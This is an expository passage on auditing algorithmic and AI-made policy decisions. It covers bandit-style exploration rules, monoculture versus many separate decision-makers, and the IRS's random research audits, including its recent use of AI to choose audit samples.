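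Hospitals would have found it hard to game the 3 percent profit limit because HHS used the profits reported in their most recently filed cost reports, which they couldn't lower after hearing about the limit. Once a rule is permanent, people can plan for it, and those who manage to get just inside the cutoff may differ from those who don't.

People may also respond to a cutoff without cheating. *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* (2026) gives the example of a selective university raising its admissions threshold, which may lead students to study harder. Applicants just above and just below the threshold would both have studied harder, so comparing them would miss this effect. The paper proposes randomizing the threshold across groups and also comparing people on either side of it within each group. That requires several versions of the rule, which a system applying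 one rule everywhere would have to introduce on purpose.

Spillovers could distort the hospital estimates too. If a hospital used its grant to hire nurses away from an unfunded neighbor, the jump at the boundary would include the neighbor's loss and overstate the grant's benefit. The estimates would also miss any effect that the relief program had on all hospitals alike, just as the estimates for Germany's minimum wage missed its nationwide effects.

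### If a language model made the decisions

A language model that read an application and answered "approve" or "deny" would have no short list of cutoffs to publish. That alone would not prevent an audit, because the auditor only has to be able to run the rule. Narita and Yata's examples include neural networks that detect disease from image pixels.

In one respect a language model would be easier to audit than a judge, because nothing can affect its decision except through its inputs. But those inputs include the application, the model's instructions, any documents it looked up, and anything it kept from earlier cases. The operator would have to log them all and preserve the exact version of the model. If the operator replaced the model every few months and deleted the old one, the auditor could no longer rerun the old model's decisions.

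Defining a neighborhood is harder. An auditor can make up a hospital with a profit margin of 3.1 percent instead of 3.0, but there is no obvious way to make a similarly small change to an applicant's letter. When some inputs are categories, such as a hospital's type of ownership, Narita and Yata hold the category fixed and vary only the numbers. Their proof assumes a limited number of categories with many cases in each, whereas every letter is different. The model could instead turn each application into a fixed set of recorded scores, and a simple published rule could decide from those. The auditor could then use the ordinary method, but the decision would not take into account anything the scores left out.

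Randomness in the model's answers could be more useful. Language models usually choose their words partly by chance, so the same application may succeed on one run and fail on another. Suppose the auditor reruns an application 1,000 times and the model approves it 300 times. If the original decision was a single run under the same settings, that applicant had a 30 percent chance of approval. Overlap then holds for every application that gets different answers on different runs, and the auditor needs no boundary or neighborhood. Overlap would still fail for applications that get the same answer every time. An operator might also remove the randomness, because applicants would reasonably object to a decision that could have gone the other way on identical facts.

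Gaming would probably be worse than in the hospital case. An applicant with access to a similar model could redraft a letter until that model approved it, so the people just inside the boundary might be those with the most time or the best advice.

The auditor would also need permission to run the model. Dimmery and Munger note that statisticians call assignment probabilities "known" without saying who knows them. In practice, it is often a few large technology companies. If only the operator of a national AI system could rerun its decisions, an outside auditor would have to accept the operator's figures for how close each case had been to being decided differently.

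## Simulated policy choice: one greedy learner compared with many

HHS wrote its hospital rule before seeing any results from the grants. A system that set policy for decades would keep changing its choices as results came in, and those choices would determine which results it saw next. Computer scientists study this as a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. Each pull shows the gambler what that machine paid, but not what the others would have paid.

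### How one unlucky trial becomes permanent

Suppose a government can choose policy A, which succeeds 60 percent of the time, or policy B, which succeeds 50 percent of the time, but doesn't know these rates. It tries each policy once, then follows a greedy rule, always choosing the policy with the higher success rate so far and tossing a coin to break ties.

| First trial of A | First trial of B | Chance | What happens next |
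|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Fails | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | A forever |
| Fails | Succeeds | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | B forever |
| Fails | Fails | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | Whichever succeeds first, forever |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | Some switching, then either one forever |

When A fails and B succeeds, A's average is 0 and B's is 1. B will later fail about half the time, but its first success keeps its average above 0, so the government never tries A again. If both first trials fail, B is the first to succeed 45 percent of the time (0.5 ÷ 1.1), which adds 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.09. The greedy rule therefore ends up with the worse policy at least 29 percent of the time (0.2 + 0.09).

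Suppose an auditor examines the records of a government that got stuck in this way. After 1,000 trials, the records show about 500 successes in 999 trials of B and one trial of A, which failed. The auditor can estimate B's success rate to within about 3 points. For A, the 95 percent interval runs from 0 to 97.5 percent, and a million more trials of B would not narrow it. A greedy learner's records also tend to understate the success rates of the policies it abandons, because it keeps testing a policy after early good luck, which corrects the estimate, but stops testing one after early bad luck.

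Now suppose five provinces each run their own first trials and follow the same rule without seeing one another's results. The chance that A fails and B succeeds in all five is 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about 1 in 3,000. Each province is still as likely as before to get stuck, and the chance that at least one gets stuck this way is 67 percent. But someone who collected the records of all five would nearly always find a province that had kept using A, and could tell the others how well A had worked there.

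### Stopping too early on purpose

A greedy rule learns badly because it ignores the value of learning. In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) considered a seller who does take that value into account. The seller doesn't know which of several prices would earn the most and can find out only by charging them. Rothschild showed that even a seller who follows the best long-run strategy may settle on the wrong price and never discover the mistake, an outcome economists call incomplete learning.

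A model by Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, makes it possible to calculate how often this happens. A health authority has an old drug worth s a year. A new drug is worth g a year on average if it is good and nothing if it is bad. A good drug produces clear successes at random times, and the first one proves that it is good. Until then, the authority's belief p that the drug is good keeps falling. A greedy authority gives up once gp is less than s. An authority that plans ahead continues until p falls to

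p* = μs / ((μ + 1)(g − s) + μs),

where μ is the rate at which the authority discounts the future, divided by the rate at which a good drug produces successes.

Take s = 1, g = 2 and μ = 1. The greedy authority gives up when p reaches 1/2, and the one that plans ahead gives up when p reaches 1/3. If both start with p at 0.6, the greedy authority will abandon a good drug 67 percent of the time and the other 33 percent of the time. The second authority reasons correctly, because at p = 1/3 patients would lose more from another year of testing than the remaining chance of a discovery is worth. An outside evaluator might still want the test to continue, but the authority's calculation, like the ones economists made for central banks, leaves out the value of letting others check its work.

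### Three ways to keep exploring

The simplest remedy is for the government to ignore its records with probability ε and pick a policy at random. If ε is 0.1 and there are two policies, a government stuck on B would still try A about once in every 20 trials, and A's average would eventually overtake B's. Even after A is clearly ahead, however, 5 percent of trials would still use B, and each of those yields a tenth of a success less on average than a trial of A. A government can reduce this loss by lowering ε as it learns.

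An upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, instead gives each policy a bonus for uncertainty. A common version scores each policy as

average + √(2 ln t / n),

where t counts all trials so far and n counts the trials of that policy. The government chooses the policy with the higher score. Suppose A failed its only trial and B has succeeded in two of three. A's score is √(2 ln 4) = 1.67. B's is 0.67 + √(2 ln 4 / 3) = 1.63, so the next trial goes to A. The bonus of a neglected policy keeps growing, so the rule never abandons a policy for good.

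Thompson sampling keeps a range of plausible success rates for each policy and updates it after every trial. To choose a policy, it draws one rate at random from each range and picks the policy with the higher draw. If it started with all rates equally likely, then after A's failure and B's success it would give A the next trial with probability 1/6. It chooses promising or little-tried policies fairly often and rarely chooses clearly bad ones.

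The table gives approximate costs in lost successes, compared with a government that knew from the start that A was better.

| Rule | After 10,000 trials | After 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, stuck on B | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Random exploration with ε = 0.1, once A is ahead | 50 | 500 |
| UCB | 90 | 170 |

UCB loses more successes than random exploration at first because it takes hundreds of trials of each policy to tell a 60 percent success rate from a 50 percent one. After that, it rarely returns to B. Thompson sampling loses even fewer successes in the long run, when running ten times as many trials adds only about 11 lost successes. No rule that reliably finds the better policy can do much better than that.

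Random exploration is the easiest rule to audit, although it isn't the one that loses the least through exploration. Every town has at least a 5 percent chance of getting each policy, so overlap holds and an auditor can treat the random choices as a small permanent trial. Thompson sampling also randomizes, and an auditor can adjust for the changing probabilities if the operator records them. But the chance of getting the losing policy shrinks toward zero, so the evidence about that policy becomes old. UCB doesn't randomize. It tries B at times that depend on past results, so an auditor who compares A with B is comparing different periods, and a recession in one of them could distort the result.

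### One shared record or many separate ones

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) studied whether greedy choice does more damage when everyone relies on the same algorithm. They mostly defend such "monoculture". For instance, they reject the common complaint that it would shut more people out of work, because the number of jobs stays the same whichever algorithm fills them. But they consider the loss of exploration perhaps the most compelling objection.

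In the model, everyone starts with the same few trials of two options. People then arrive one at a time, and each greedily picks the option with the better average in the records they can see. Under monoculture, they see all earlier results. Under "polyculture", each person belongs to one of k groups and sees only that group's results. At the end, an observer pools all the records, and the system has failed if the truly better option doesn't have the better average.

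Hedden and Raghavan prove that over a long enough period, monoculture fails more often. Every greedy learner eventually settles on one option, because if it kept switching, it would learn both success rates accurately and stay with the better one. Let w be the chance that a learner with a given set of starting trials settles on the worse option. A single shared learner fails with chance w. With k separate learners, if some settle on each option, the observer gets unlimited data on both and can tell which is better. If all of them settle on the better option, the observer also gets the right answer. Polyculture therefore fails only if all k learners settle on the worse option, which happens with chance wᵏ, and this is smaller than w unless w is 0 or 1.

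In simulations with 1,000 rounds, monoculture also failed more often than polyculture, and adding groups reduced failures further. The theorem holds even if the separate groups divide among themselves the same total number of trials that the monoculture gets.

Separate learners are much less useful, however, if they start from the same evidence, as fifty governments would if they had all read the same flawed early study. The five provinces in the earlier example each ran their own first trials. If they had all relied on one pair of trials in which A failed and B succeeded, all five would have chosen B forever. Or suppose half of all possible starting records give each learner a 10 percent chance of settling on the worse policy, and the other half give it a 90 percent chance. One learner would settle on the worse policy 50 percent of the time. Five learners would all do so 30 percent of the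 time if they shared a starting record, but only 3 percent of the time if each had a separate one.

### Pooling what the separate learners know

Hedden and Raghavan answer their own objection by arguing that one system can combine many, which they call an ensemble. They tested this in a simulation of hiring where firms choose among 100 candidates in each of 200 rounds, and each candidate can work for only one firm at a time. Firms that began with their own five observations of every candidate (polyculture) did better than firms that all began with the same five. But firms that all began with the pooled observations of the separate firms lost much less from bad choices than firms in either of the other cases. An observer could also identify the best candidates about as well as under polyculture.

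This result applies only partly to policy. With ten firms, the ensemble started with 50 observations of each candidate, while the ordinary monoculture had five. Because no two firms could hire the same person, firms that agreed on the ranking still had to try candidates further down the list. No similar limit forces a government to try different programs, since it can give every town the same one at once. Hedden and Raghavan say that where everyone is free to choose the same option, their theorem gives a strong reason to prefer polyculture.

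Suppose the five provinces pool their first trials of A and B and then become one greedy learner. There is a 19 percent chance that A has succeeded at most twice in five trials while B has succeeded more often. The pooled system would then choose B and might never return to A. A central system that replaced fifty governments could combine their past experience on its first day, but it would then get no new independent judgments from them.

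Their other reply is that real platforms explore. Netflix and Google don't show only what currently looks best, and users tolerate this. Hedden and Raghavan focused on greedy choice because few people would accept a worse car or restaurant to inform later customers, and because there is no planner to impose a better rule on everyone. An AI system that set policy everywhere would be such a planner and could run UCB from the first day, although residents of a town given the apparently worse program might object as much as the car buyer would.

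### When variety makes exploration free

Under some conditions, a greedy rule keeps testing both policies while giving each town the one it estimates is best there. Suppose B succeeds half the time in every town. A succeeds more often where unemployment is higher, with probability 0.6 + 0.2x, where x runs evenly from −1 in the towns with the lowest unemployment to 1 in those with the highest. After some early bad luck, the government estimates A's probability of success as 0.4 + 0.2x. If it had to choose one policy for all towns, it would drop A, because A's estimated average of 0.4 is below B's 0.5. But if it chooses greedily for each town, it still gives A to the quarter of towns where x is above 0.5. A succeeds more often there than expected, so the government raises its estimate and extends A to the three-quarters of towns where A is better than B.

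Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2021), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, prove that with two options and enough variety among cases, a greedy rule's losses grow no faster than those of the best possible rule. They also propose Greedy-First, which starts greedily and explores only if the data suggest that it isn't learning. In their simulations, it outperformed UCB and Thompson sampling. Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2020), in *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits*, find that with enough variety, a greedy rule nearly matches the best rule for the particular problem. These results matter most where deliberate exploration would be unethical, as it can be in medicine.

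Free exploration requires a policy that differs from town to town, so a uniform policy rules it out. Free exploration also relies on a formula that uses results from one kind of town to predict results in another. If A worked quite differently in places with low unemployment, results from places with high unemployment would mislead the government. An auditor would have to trust the same formula for any town far from the cutoff between A and B.

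### Why separate governments may try too little

The five provinces explored more than a single learner partly because they couldn't see one another's results. Once they can, each has a reason to wait for the others. Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, describe information from trials as a public good, because the government that runs a trial bears the whole burden but everyone learns from it. But they also find that a government may run more trials now because doing so can encourage others to run trials later, and it will learn from those trials too.

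Keller and colleagues' model shows how much authorities can lose by waiting. If N authorities act together, the belief at which they should give up on the new drug comes from the formula for a single authority, with μ + N in place of μ + 1. If each authority instead decides for itself, and all behave alike, they give up at the same belief as a single authority would.

| Who decides | Belief at which testing stops | Chance of abandoning a good drug |
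|---|---|---|
| One greedy authority | 1/2 | 67% |
| One authority that plans ahead | 1/3 | 33% |
| Five that plan ahead, each deciding for itself | 1/3 | 33% |
| Five that plan ahead, deciding together | 1/7 | 11% |

If no success occurs, the five separate authorities do no more testing in total than one would alone. This model has no encouragement effect, because everyone learns all they need to know from the first success.

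Hörner, Klein and Rady (2019), in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, argue that this is too pessimistic about separate governments. The earlier models assume that governments respond only to their current beliefs about the policy, not to who has been testing it. If governments could threaten to stop testing whenever one of them shirked, they could reach the efficient outcome when results are noisy and accumulate gradually. The threat doesn't work when a single success settles the question, because everyone then adopts the policy whether or not someone shirked. Hörner and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment on this last case, in which people didn't play the best available strategy but tended to take turns.

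Governments may also run the wrong trials. *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2015) models two districts that want somewhat different policies, such as a more or a less market-based health reform. Each chooses a version and decides whether to pay for a trial of it. A district whose trial fails can copy its neighbor's success, but it gains less from a version far from its own preferences. The two districts together would do best to test versions close to each other's preferences, so that either could use the other's success. Instead, each may choose a version its neighbor will dislike, so that the neighbor has to run its own trial.

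In one numerical example from Callander and Harstad's 2013 draft, each trial has a one-in-three chance of success and costs a quarter of what a success is worth. A district's loss from a policy is the square of the policy's distance from the one it prefers. If the two districts' preferred policies are 0.4 apart, the best plan would have them test versions 0.22 apart, but left to themselves they test versions 0.63 apart. The trials are then less useful to both the neighboring district and a researcher, because they test two quite different reforms.

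A benevolent and powerful center could order the right trials. Callander and Harstad also consider a more limited one, which lets two districts experiment and then imposes a single policy on both. The districts compete to have their own version chosen, which can lead them to run more useful trials. But this arrangement is better than leaving districts alone only if trials usually fail and there are few districts. With 50 states, the chance that a trial succeeds would have to be below 2 percent. Separate districts would also choose the best trials without central control over policy if each district that copied a success paid the right amount to the district that produced it.

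Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, make a more direct case for central government. They point out that national governments often run different policies in different places. One 2003 survey counted well over 100 British pilot schemes in five years, and noted a concern that the country would run out of untouched areas for new tests. In their model, separate governments run too few trials, and when some experiments look better than others, they all choose the most promising one. A central government spreads its trials across several policies. But its politicians usually run too many trials, because they need to win only a majority of districts and can put the riskiest experiments in the others.

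Districts duplicate one another's trials in Cai and Treisman's model but make them too different in Callander and Harstad's. The results differ because Callander and Harstad let a district discourage copying by choosing a version of a policy that suits its neighbor badly. Cai and Treisman's districts don't have that option, so each picks the experiment with the best prospects.

### What the answer depends on

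The two sides describe separate governments in opposite ways. Hedden and Raghavan's groups in the two-option model never plan ahead and can't see one another's results, while Bolton and Harris's players plan ahead and see everything. If the greedy groups could see one another's results, they would all make the same choice and become one greedy learner. If the players who plan ahead couldn't see one another's results, they couldn't free-ride, but each would have to learn alone. Real states are somewhere in between, because they see what other states have done, usually after a delay, and may not be persuaded by it. The delay probably helps, because it keeps several policies in use long enough to produce evidence about each.

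Whether the center explores matters even more. A greedy center produces worse evidence than many greedy governments, but a center that explores can avoid permanent lock-in and has nobody to free-ride on. An AI system whose objective was to maximize each year's results would be greedy. One that also valued later results would explore, but only as far as that improved its own choices. The benefit to outside auditors would count only if someone added it to the objective.

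All of these models assume that a learner measures success correctly. A single system that measured the wrong thing could explore carefully for decades and only become more certain of the wrong answer. Separate governments that measured success in different ways would at least disagree, which would give someone a reason to investigate.

The models also keep success rates fixed. If A became better than B only after an economic crisis, trials from before the crisis would not reveal it, and UCB might take a long time to detect the change because its averages would still include the old results. When success rates can change, a government has to keep exploring for as long as it sets policy, as a tax agency does when it audits a new random sample of returns each year.

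## Tax audits: a central agency that keeps a random sample

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, conducts most of its audits because it suspects someone underpaid. Every year it also audits a few thousand people picked at least partly at random, to learn how much tax goes unpaid nationwide. No state or city enforces the federal income tax in its own way, so researchers can't compare places as they did with Medicaid. Most of what the IRS knows about the evasion its targeted audits miss comes from these random audits.

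### Why suspects make a poor sample

The IRS calls its targeted audits operational audits. It selects many of the returns with a computer score, the Discriminant Function (DIF), which is higher for returns that are likely to need a large correction. The examiner usually checks only specific items on the return.

Targeted audits can't show how much unpaid tax people owe in total. Holtzblatt (2026), in *The State of Federal Tax Administration in 2026*, reports that the IRS audited 0.3 percent of individual returns for 2020, down from 1 percent for 2010. If those audits found an average of $10,000 in unpaid tax, the other 99.7 percent of taxpayers would probably owe much less on average, because the IRS chose returns that looked wrong, but the audits wouldn't show how much less. Court records of released defendants have the same defect. Targeted audits also tend to miss kinds of evasion the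 agency doesn't already suspect.

For these reasons the IRS runs the National Research Program (NRP). It sorts individual returns into groups by income, self-employment and the tax credits people claim, and draws returns at random from each group. Examiners check each return almost line by line. Some groups have a higher chance of selection than others, so the IRS weights the results to represent all taxpayers. The IRS uses these results to estimate the tax gap (the tax people owe minus what they pay on time) and to calibrate the DIF score. It does not use operational audits for the score or for its estimate of how much income individuals fail to report.

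*Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives the size of the research sample over time.

| Tax year | Returns in the research sample |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 45,000 |
| 2006 | 12,800 |
| 2007–2014 | 12,500 to 14,200 a year |
| 2015 | 14,200 |
| 2016 | 3,400 |
| 2017 and 2018 | 4,000 a year |
| 2019 | 8,000 |
| 2020 | 1,500 |
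| 2021 | 4,000 |

The drop in 2006 did less harm than it appears to, because the IRS began to combine three years of audits into each estimate. The drop in 2016 came from a shortage of money and staff. Going from 14,200 returns to 4,000 under the same design would nearly double the sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Estimates for smaller groups lose more precision. The sample once included over 2,500 people a year who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, and now includes fewer than 500.

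Even when returns are chosen at random, examiners don't find all the unreported income on them. The IRS adjusts for this by comparing examiners. If one regularly finds more unreported business income than colleagues do on similar returns, the IRS infers that the colleagues missed some. For 2014 to 2016, this adjustment raised the estimate of individual underreporting from $145 billion a year to $278 billion, so almost half of the estimate is unpaid tax that no examiner found. The estimate still excludes evasion that every examiner misses. In one IRS pilot, two groups of examiners independently reviewed returns with incomes above $30 million, and they generally flagged different problems.

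The adjustment depends on disagreements between examiners, much as the bail studies depended on disagreements between judges. An AI examiner that checked every return the same way might find more unpaid tax, but it would remove the differences that the IRS now uses to estimate what its examiners overlook.

### Weighting a lopsided sample by hand

An agency can audit likely evaders far more often than other people and still estimate the average correctly, provided that it knows each return's chance of selection. The method is inverse-probability weighting, and statisticians call the version that Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952 the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. With N returns in total, it is

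estimated average = (1/N) × the sum of r/p over all audited returns,

where r is the unpaid tax that an audit finds and p is the chance that the agency would audit that return. A return with a 1 percent chance of selection stands for 100 returns like it, so it counts 100 times.

Suppose the agency receives 1,000 returns and considers 100 of them risky. It audits each of those 100 with probability 0.5 and each of the other 900 with probability 0.01.

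| | Returns | Average unpaid tax | Chance of audit | Expected audits | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 100 | $5,000 | 0.5 | 50 | 2 | $500,000 |
| Other | 900 | $200 | 0.01 | 9 | 100 | $180,000 |

The true average is (100 × $5,000 + 900 × $200) ÷ 1,000, or $680. The 59 audits find $251,800 in all, or about $4,268 each, more than six times the true average. The weighted totals add up to $680,000, or $680 for each of the 1,000 returns, which matches the true average.

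The correction makes the estimate right on average, but any single estimate may be far off. If one of the nine ordinary taxpayers in the sample owed $5,000 instead of $200, the estimate would rise from $680 to $1,160. Taxpayers with a small chance of selection get large weights, which makes the result depend on a few people.

If the agency stops auditing the 900 altogether, the weighted total falls to $500,000 and the estimate to $500. A careful auditor would notice the gap, because the weights of the audited returns now add up to 100 when there are 1,000 returns. Dividing the total by 100 instead would give $5,000, which is much worse. The audits contain no information about what the 900 owe. A model could predict the missing amounts, but the agency's records would fit a prediction of $50 each, for an average of $545, just as well as a prediction of $1,000 each, for an average of $1,400.

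### Raising money and measuring the gap with the same audits

Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, asked whether the IRS could use a single set of audits for both purposes. Several of them worked at the agency, and they had the research audits for tax years 2006 to 2014. They treated the audited returns as the whole population. Examiners had checked every return, so the team could calculate the true average and measure how far each method's estimate was from it.

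In each simulated year, a program picked 600 returns from a pool of more than 10,000 and estimated the average unpaid tax in the whole pool. The program received its audit results a year late, so it chose at random for the first two years. A model made of many decision trees predicted the correction on each return from about 500 items, including every figure the taxpayer had reported. Henderson and colleagues repeated the simulation on 20 overlapping subsets of the data.

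They compared several ways of using the predictions. Greedy selection took the 600 returns with the highest predicted corrections. The ε-greedy method did the same but replaced a fraction ε of the picks with random ones. Optimistic selection, a relative of the UCB rule for bandit problems, gave a bonus to returns for which the decision trees' predictions differed. All three estimated the population average using the model's predictions for every return, including unaudited ones.

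Their own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, makes every choice partly random and records the odds. It converts the predicted corrections into scores and groups returns with similar scores into bins. For each audit, it picks a bin with probability proportional to the bin's average score, then picks a return at random from that bin. Suppose there are three bins: 6,000 returns with an average score of 0.1, 3,000 with an average of 0.3, and the riskiest 1,000 with an average of 0.6. Of 600 audits, about 60 would go to the first bin, 180 to the second and 360 to the third. A return's chance of an audit would be 1, 6 or 36 percent, depending on its bin, and the agency could weight the results to account for these odds.

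One setting controls how steeply the scores rise with predicted risk. A steeper rise brings in more money, but it makes the estimate less stable because the safest returns then get larger weights. The agency can limit this by guaranteeing each bin a minimum share of the audits.

In the table, bias is how far a method's average estimate over the 20 runs was from the true average, and spread is the standard deviation of its estimates across runs. The last column counts audits that found less than $200.

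| Method | Unpaid tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits that found almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Optimistic | $42.4 million | 15.3% | 9.4% | 38.6% |
| ε-greedy, estimate from the model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| ε-greedy, estimate from the random picks only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
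| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for a steadier estimate | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| All audits random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Greedy selection found the most money but gave the most biased estimate, with an error of 16.4 percent. An error that size in the official figure for individual underreporting would be about $46 billion a year. Choosing a tenth of the audits at random cut the bias to 6.1 percent and reduced revenue by about 5 percent. The drop in revenue may not be real, because the uncertainty ranges for revenue overlap for every method except fully random selection.

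Greedy selection probably did well because varied cases provide some exploration without deliberate randomization, as Bastani and colleagues found in other problems. Tax returns differ so much, and the model's errors were so large, that the greedy program audited many of the same kinds of returns as a random sample would have. These audits were enough to keep revenue high but not to measure the population.

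Optimistic selection audited people with higher incomes than greedy selection did, but it didn't find more money. The model's errors were largest for high incomes, perhaps because the sample contained few high earners or because even research audits miss much of what they owe. An uncertainty bonus is useful when another audit would reduce the uncertainty. Here the method couldn't distinguish uncertainty that more data would reduce from outcomes that are simply hard to predict, so it kept selecting audits that did little to improve the model.

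The ε-greedy method with the model's estimate has the lowest total error. Its typical error, combining bias and spread, is about 10 percent, compared with 25 percent for the steadier version of Adaptive Bin Sampling and 15 percent for fully random audits. Henderson and colleagues still consider biased estimates unacceptable for many public uses, and there are good reasons to agree. An agency can calculate the spread of a weighted estimate from its own sample and publish a margin of error. It can't do that for the bias, which Henderson and colleagues could measure only because they had random audits of the whole pool. Spread also averages out over time. If the errors were independent, averaging ten estimates would reduce a spread of 24.5 percent to about 8 percent but leave a bias of 16.4 percent unchanged.

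Adaptive Bin Sampling is still far from replacing the research program. A spread of 24.5 percent is too large for most purposes, although it would shrink with more than 600 audits a year. The simulated programs also started with two years of random data and audited up to 6 percent of the pool, about twenty times the real rate for 2020 returns. Greedy selection would probably explore less in real conditions. The simulation also doesn't account for taxpayers changing their behavior once they work out which returns attract an audit.

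### Auditing people who did nothing wrong

A research audit can take a lot of an honest person's time. More than half of the fully random audits in the simulation found almost nothing. Critics have long objected that random audits burden people who comply while known evasion goes unexamined. Some research also suggests that people whose audits lead to no correction may comply less afterwards.

Random audits affect few people. Americans file well over 100 million individual returns a year, so with a sample of 4,000, the average taxpayer's chance of being selected is less than 1 in 25,000. Targeted audits also burden honest people, since even with greedy selection, over a third of audits found almost nothing.

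The research audits also help to spare honest taxpayers, because the IRS uses them to calibrate its DIF score. Suppose half of the 4,000 people in the research sample owe nothing, and the agency conducts 400,000 targeted audits a year. If the research improved the score enough to lower the share of pointless targeted audits by half a percentage point, it would spare 2,000 honest people, as many as it burdened. Nobody appears to have measured the improvement, so this defense of the research audits is plausible but unproven.

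Adaptive Bin Sampling gives everyone a small chance of an audit but concentrates on returns that look risky. In the simulation, 38 percent of its audits found almost nothing, compared with 53 percent for a fully random sample, but its estimate was noisier.

Random audits may also improve compliance directly. The Korea Daily's *IRS Audit Delays Surge Amid Workforce Cuts, $2.4 Trillion Tax Loss Feared* relays a New York Times account of University of Pennsylvania research, which reportedly found that people who undergo random audits tend to pay more tax over the following decade. This indirect account is weak evidence, and it conflicts with the worry about people whose audits found nothing. But because people are picked at random, researchers can test the claim by comparing the later tax payments of those who were picked with those of people who weren't.

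An unnecessary audit also does far less harm than releasing a dangerous defendant at random to test a bail algorithm. The taxpayer loses time, worries and may have to pay an accountant. The case for keeping random audits seems strong, though this burden is a good reason to keep the sample no larger than the estimates require.

### AI chooses part of the research sample

In tax year 2019 the IRS began using AI to choose returns for the research program itself. Its models predict how likely each return is to be wrong and how large the error would be. The agency draws two samples. For the first, of 1,500 returns, it groups returns by how much they might reveal about new or rarely seen kinds of evasion, and picks at random within each group. Every return has some chance of selection. For the second, of 2,500 returns, it favors those where an audit is likely to produce a large correction.

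The first sample, about a tenth the size of the 2015 sample, preserves overlap, which any weighted estimate for the whole population requires. The second should improve what the IRS knows about people with high incomes, but it is closer to a targeted audit program. IRS officials told GAO that the smaller samples would make the tax gap estimate more uncertain, and that they were looking for ways to add data from operational audits. Adaptive Bin Sampling shows one way to do that safely, but it works only if the agency knows the probability that it would choose each operational audit.

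For 2019, the IRS selected 4,000 returns with the old method and 4,000 with the new one. It then dropped the old method before it had the results, so 2019 is the only year for which it can compare the two directly. GAO found no evaluation plan and no targets the new method had to meet. Several key documents were still drafts, and no set of them contained everything an analyst needed to run or update the models. Officials said they regarded the project as a pilot, although they had already decided to continue it.

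According to GAO, the IRS had finished three of the six recommended improvements by August 2025, including the technical instructions for running the models. In May 2025, its work on a procedure for validating the models was on hold because of competing priorities.

AI is also changing how the IRS picks its targeted audits. *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), reviewed models that look for unusual patterns in current returns instead of learning from past audits. The IRS had no process for checking whether the models did better than the methods they replaced. In a pilot of one model the IRS had not yet adopted, the audits produced more money per hour but were also more likely to find nothing wrong.

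The inspector general recommended using the results of finished audits to improve the models, for example by no longer suggesting an issue that keeps proving unproductive. That makes sense in the short run, but once the model stops suggesting an issue, examiners will rarely look at it, and targeted audits may not reveal that it has become a problem again. Research audits could reveal it, because their examiners check nearly the whole return.

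By June 2025 the IRS had 126 uses of AI, up from 10 in August 2022, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The IRS left 65 of them out of its public inventory because they were too sensitive or were still research.

### Fewer examiners and a missing estimate

As the use of AI grew, the agency lost many of the people who could check it. In 2025, the research division, which produces the tax gap estimates, lost 63 employees who worked on AI, as The Washington Times (2026) reports from the same audit. It isn't clear how many of them had worked on the research sample. Even in 2024, fewer than ten people were preparing the tax gap estimates, alongside other work.

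The IRS also lost about 27 percent of its examination and collection staff between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, according to the Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026). The agency began about 30 percent fewer audits of individuals, and audit revenue fell from roughly $10 billion to $6.5 billion. However, Treasury officials told Reuters that total enforcement revenue rose by 12 percent in the first five months of fiscal year 2026, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*.

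Neither revenue figure shows whether people are cheating more. Audit revenue would fall if the IRS had fewer examiners and evasion stayed the same, or if people became more honest. Many audits take years, so money that arrives in 2026 may come from cases opened well before the cuts. To distinguish these explanations, the IRS needs to conduct new random audits and publish the results.

The IRS last published a tax gap figure in October 2024, when it projected a gap of $696 billion for tax year 2022. The next was due in the fall of 2025. Barry Johnson, a former head of IRS research, argues in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the agency should release it on schedule, as a baseline for judging the staff cuts and recent changes in tax law. Frank Bisignano, the chief executive of the IRS, has questioned how useful the estimates are and wants to know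 how much of the gap the agency could realistically close. Johnson thinks the question is reasonable but doesn't justify delaying the existing series. The IRS still had not published the update on November 17, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* (2026).

The tax blogger Kay Bell, in *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount*, suggests that the administration is hiding a fall in tax collection. That is speculation, and the missing figure covers 2023, before the cuts. But the IRS controls the release of a number that outsiders use to judge it, and choosing audits at random does not stop the agency from withholding the results.

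Even the published projections reveal little about recent behavior. The projection for 2022 implies that people paid 85 percent of their taxes on time, the same share as in 2014 to 2016. The shares match because the IRS mostly applied the compliance rates from those years to newer returns. If people had started cheating more in 2020, the projection would not have shown it.

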